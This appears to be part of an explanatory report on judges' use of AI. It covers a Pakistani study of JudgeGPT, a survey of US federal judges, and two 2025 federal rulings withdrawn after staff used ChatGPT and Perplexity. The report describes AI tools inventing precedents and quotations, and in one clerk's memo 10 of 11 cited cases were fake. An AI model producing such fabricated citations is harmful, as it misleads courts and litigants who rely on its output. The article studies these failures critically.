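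Appeals are indirect evidence of mistakes. A party may not notice that a precedent is invented, or may notice but lack the money to appeal. The appeal rate would also fall if most of the extra rulings were in simple, uncontested cases, even if rulings in difficult cases had become worse. Reversals by the High Courts would be better evidence of errors, but the researchers could not yet observe any and expect that this may take several years.

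They also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges wrote before and after the courses. A detection program classified 15 percent of the text from the group without JudgeGPT as AI-generated. The estimated increase was 8.5 percentage points for judges who used JudgeGPT after the targeted course and 28 points for those who used it after the general course. The second estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 60. A stricter statistical test could not rule out that JudgeGPT had no effect in either group.

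To measure quality, the researchers had a language model compare opinions written by the same judge before and after the course. The model rated the later opinion better in 42 percent of comparisons for judges without JudgeGPT, and in about 59 percent for those who used it after the targeted course. This difference was also not significant on the stricter test. Two Pakistani lawyers who assessed a sample agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other, roughly 70 percent of the time.

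The lawyers saw only the opinions, not the case files, so a clear, well-organized opinion that misstated a witness's testimony could still score well. The judges also submitted the opinions as coursework, so they may have chosen ones they were proud of. According to the article's ethics appendix, access without the targeted course may lower the quality of opinions. The estimate for that group is actually positive, though very uncertain.

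None of this directly tests automation bias. The researchers already have the stored JudgeGPT conversations, so they could get closer by looking for wrong answers in them and checking whether the same mistakes turned up in the judges' opinions.

### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

The stored conversations do show what the judges wanted from the chatbot. A language model sorted the prompts of 805 judges by task. This is the average share of a judge's conversations that went to each one:

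| Task | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| General question about the law | 40% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 17% |
| Writing new text | 15% |
| Finding statutes or precedents | 12% |
| Suggesting how to rule in a particular case | 8% |
| Summarizing a document or answering questions about it | 4% |
| Other | 5% |

The model also sorted the conversations by how much of the thinking the judge left to JudgeGPT. In about 55 percent, the judge wanted information. In 17 percent, the judge had already decided everything of substance and only wanted JudgeGPT to draft or correct the text. In 18 percent, the judge asked JudgeGPT to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the order, and gave it little more than the facts. One judge described a man suing his brother over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

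Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not seem to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That may be true of most conversations, but 18 percent is a lot for requests for a ruling. Such a request does not prove automation bias, though, because the judge may have formed an opinion first and wanted to compare it with another, or may have rejected the answer. Some of the requests were probably homework. The model that sorted the conversations was given only the judges' prompts, so its classifications do not take into account JudgeGPT's answers or what the judges did next.

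Requests for information can also lead to errors. If a judge asks an AI how long a creditor has to sue and gets the wrong answer, the mistake can decide the case, even though the judge did not delegate any part of the decision.

The targeted course warned judges that general legal questions carry a high risk of invented answers. Compared with the general course, it reduced the share of such questions among judges' requests and increased the shares of requests to improve text and to summarize it. Mehmood and colleagues also report more requests in which the judge had already made the decision.

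But the judges who took this course also used JudgeGPT much more. If judges in both groups handed over a substantive task in 18 percent of their prompts, a judge who sent 212 prompts would have made about 38 such requests, compared with four or five for a judge who sent 25. To keep the number at four or five, the targeted course would have had to reduce the share to about 2 percent. A course can therefore make each use of a chatbot safer and still give judges many more chances to rely on it wrongly.

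A Pakistani court order described in Nukta's *Use of AI in courts* warned of automation bias and told judges to "trust-but-verify."

### American federal judges

The best evidence on adoption in the United States is a survey of federal judges reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed 502 judges chosen at random from 1,738, and 112 replied. More than 60 percent of those who replied reported using AI in their work, but only 22.4 percent used any of the AI tools listed in the survey weekly or daily, and 38.4 percent had never used one.

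Even these figures are uncertain. Asked later what they used AI for, 51 percent of the judges said they didn't use it in their work. Fifteen of these judges had just reported using one of the tools, three of them every week. They may have forgotten their occasional use, or not thought of an AI feature in a legal database as AI.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. The researchers give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but this covers only random sampling error, not differences between judges who replied and judges who didn't. The figure for the whole sample would be 14 percent if none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had used AI, and 91 percent if all of them had. The true figure is probably far from both extremes, but judges who are interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, and those who use it quietly may have preferred not to.

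The judges used AI mostly for legal research (30 percent) and reviewing documents (15.5 percent). The most widely used tool was the AI search in Westlaw, a legal database that many of them already relied on. About 38 percent had used it, while 29 percent had used ChatGPT. Polites and Karahanna's work on switching could explain this preference, because a judge can try a new feature in a familiar database without giving anything up. But Westlaw's tool also draws on a collection of real cases, which is a good reason to prefer it.

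Many judges who avoided AI also gave reasons that have little to do with status quo bias. Several had no approved tool. One had let law clerks try CoCounsel, an AI legal assistant from Westlaw's owner, then banned AI for research and decisions after the team concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits. Another described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI program for a memo and found that 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. These judges had considered AI before rejecting it, but they could still develop a status quo bias if nobody tries the tools again as they improve.

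As in Pakistan, a lack of training may partly explain the low use. About 45 percent of the judges said their court administration had not provided AI training, and another 16 percent weren't sure. Of those who knew training was available, 74 percent had attended. The survey can't show whether the training had any effect, because judges who already wanted to use AI may have been more likely to attend.

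Only two of the 110 judges who answered the question said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases. But the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, whose debt cases the law students reviewed, has a pilot in which AI helps judges draft rulings. A draft resembles a recommendation more than a list of search results does, because it already contains an answer and the judge has to do some work to depart from it. The pilot would be most informative if the court randomly chose which cases came with a draft and had someone check all the rulings against the files.

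Judges also have to decide whether their staff may use AI. One in three permitted or encouraged it in chambers, 20 percent formally prohibited it, and 18 percent discouraged it without a formal ban. Another 24 percent had no official policy. Some judges did not know whether their staff used AI.

### Two withdrawn rulings

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued rulings with serious errors after members of their staff had used AI. Both withdrew the rulings when lawyers in the cases pointed out the mistakes.

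The first was an opinion by Julien Xavier Neals, a judge in New Jersey, in a securities lawsuit. According to The Washington Times (2025), it misreported the outcomes of several precedents, included quotations that did not appear in the rulings it cited, and attributed statements to the wrong people. By the time a lawyer in the case wrote to the judge, other litigants had cited the opinion as a precedent. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research. In a letter that FedScoop quotes, Neals said the intern had acted "without authorization, without disclosure" and against the policy of his chambers.

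The second was an order by Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, who on July 20 temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the state's lawyers found that the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law it blocked, made claims that the record did not support and referred to four people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* reports that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order.

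The usual review did not happen in either judge's chambers. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that Wingate's order was an early draft that several lawyers should have reviewed before it was docketed. Neals said his chambers had released a draft by mistake, which he called "human error" in a letter quoted by TribLive.

Charles Grassley, the senator who questioned both judges, warned against "laziness, apathy or overreliance on artificial assistance" in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Of these, only overreliance is close to automation bias, and it describes the staff better than the judges. The intern could have looked up the quotations, and the clerk could have compared the list of parties with the docket. If they used the AI's version without checking, they made commission errors, much like the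 students in the life-support experiment who accepted a wrong diagnosis without opening all the readings.

Automation bias can explain how the errors got into the drafts, but not why the judges issued those drafts as rulings. If Neals did not know that the intern had used ChatGPT, he was trusting a person rather than a computer. The missing review would have been a problem even if a person had written every word, although people seldom invent quotations by accident.

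This account comes from the judges themselves, who have reason to prefer a story about a misfiled draft to one about signing an order without reading it closely. The two cases are also weak evidence of how common such errors are. Lawyers on the losing side found these errors by reading the rulings carefully, and a subtler mistake, or one in a case where a party has no lawyer, could easily go unnoticed.

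Both judges changed their procedures. Wingate now requires an independent second review and printed copies of all cited cases with each final draft, according to Particle News' *Federal Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error-Filled Orders, Pledge New Safeguards*. Printed copies would probably have exposed the false quotations in Neals's opinion. They would have helped less with Wingate's own order, where most of the errors concerned the parties, the record and the text of a statute. The second reviewer would have to compare the draft with the case file to catch those errors.

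Neals adopted a written policy, added levels of review, and banned his staff from using AI for research and drafting. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that the ban dismayed supporters of the technology, including other judges and law professors who think courts would gain more by embracing it. The intern had already broken the chambers' earlier policy, so a stricter rule may not stop the next intern. It could also make staff less willing to admit that they used AI, and reviewers would then have less idea where to look for invented quotations.
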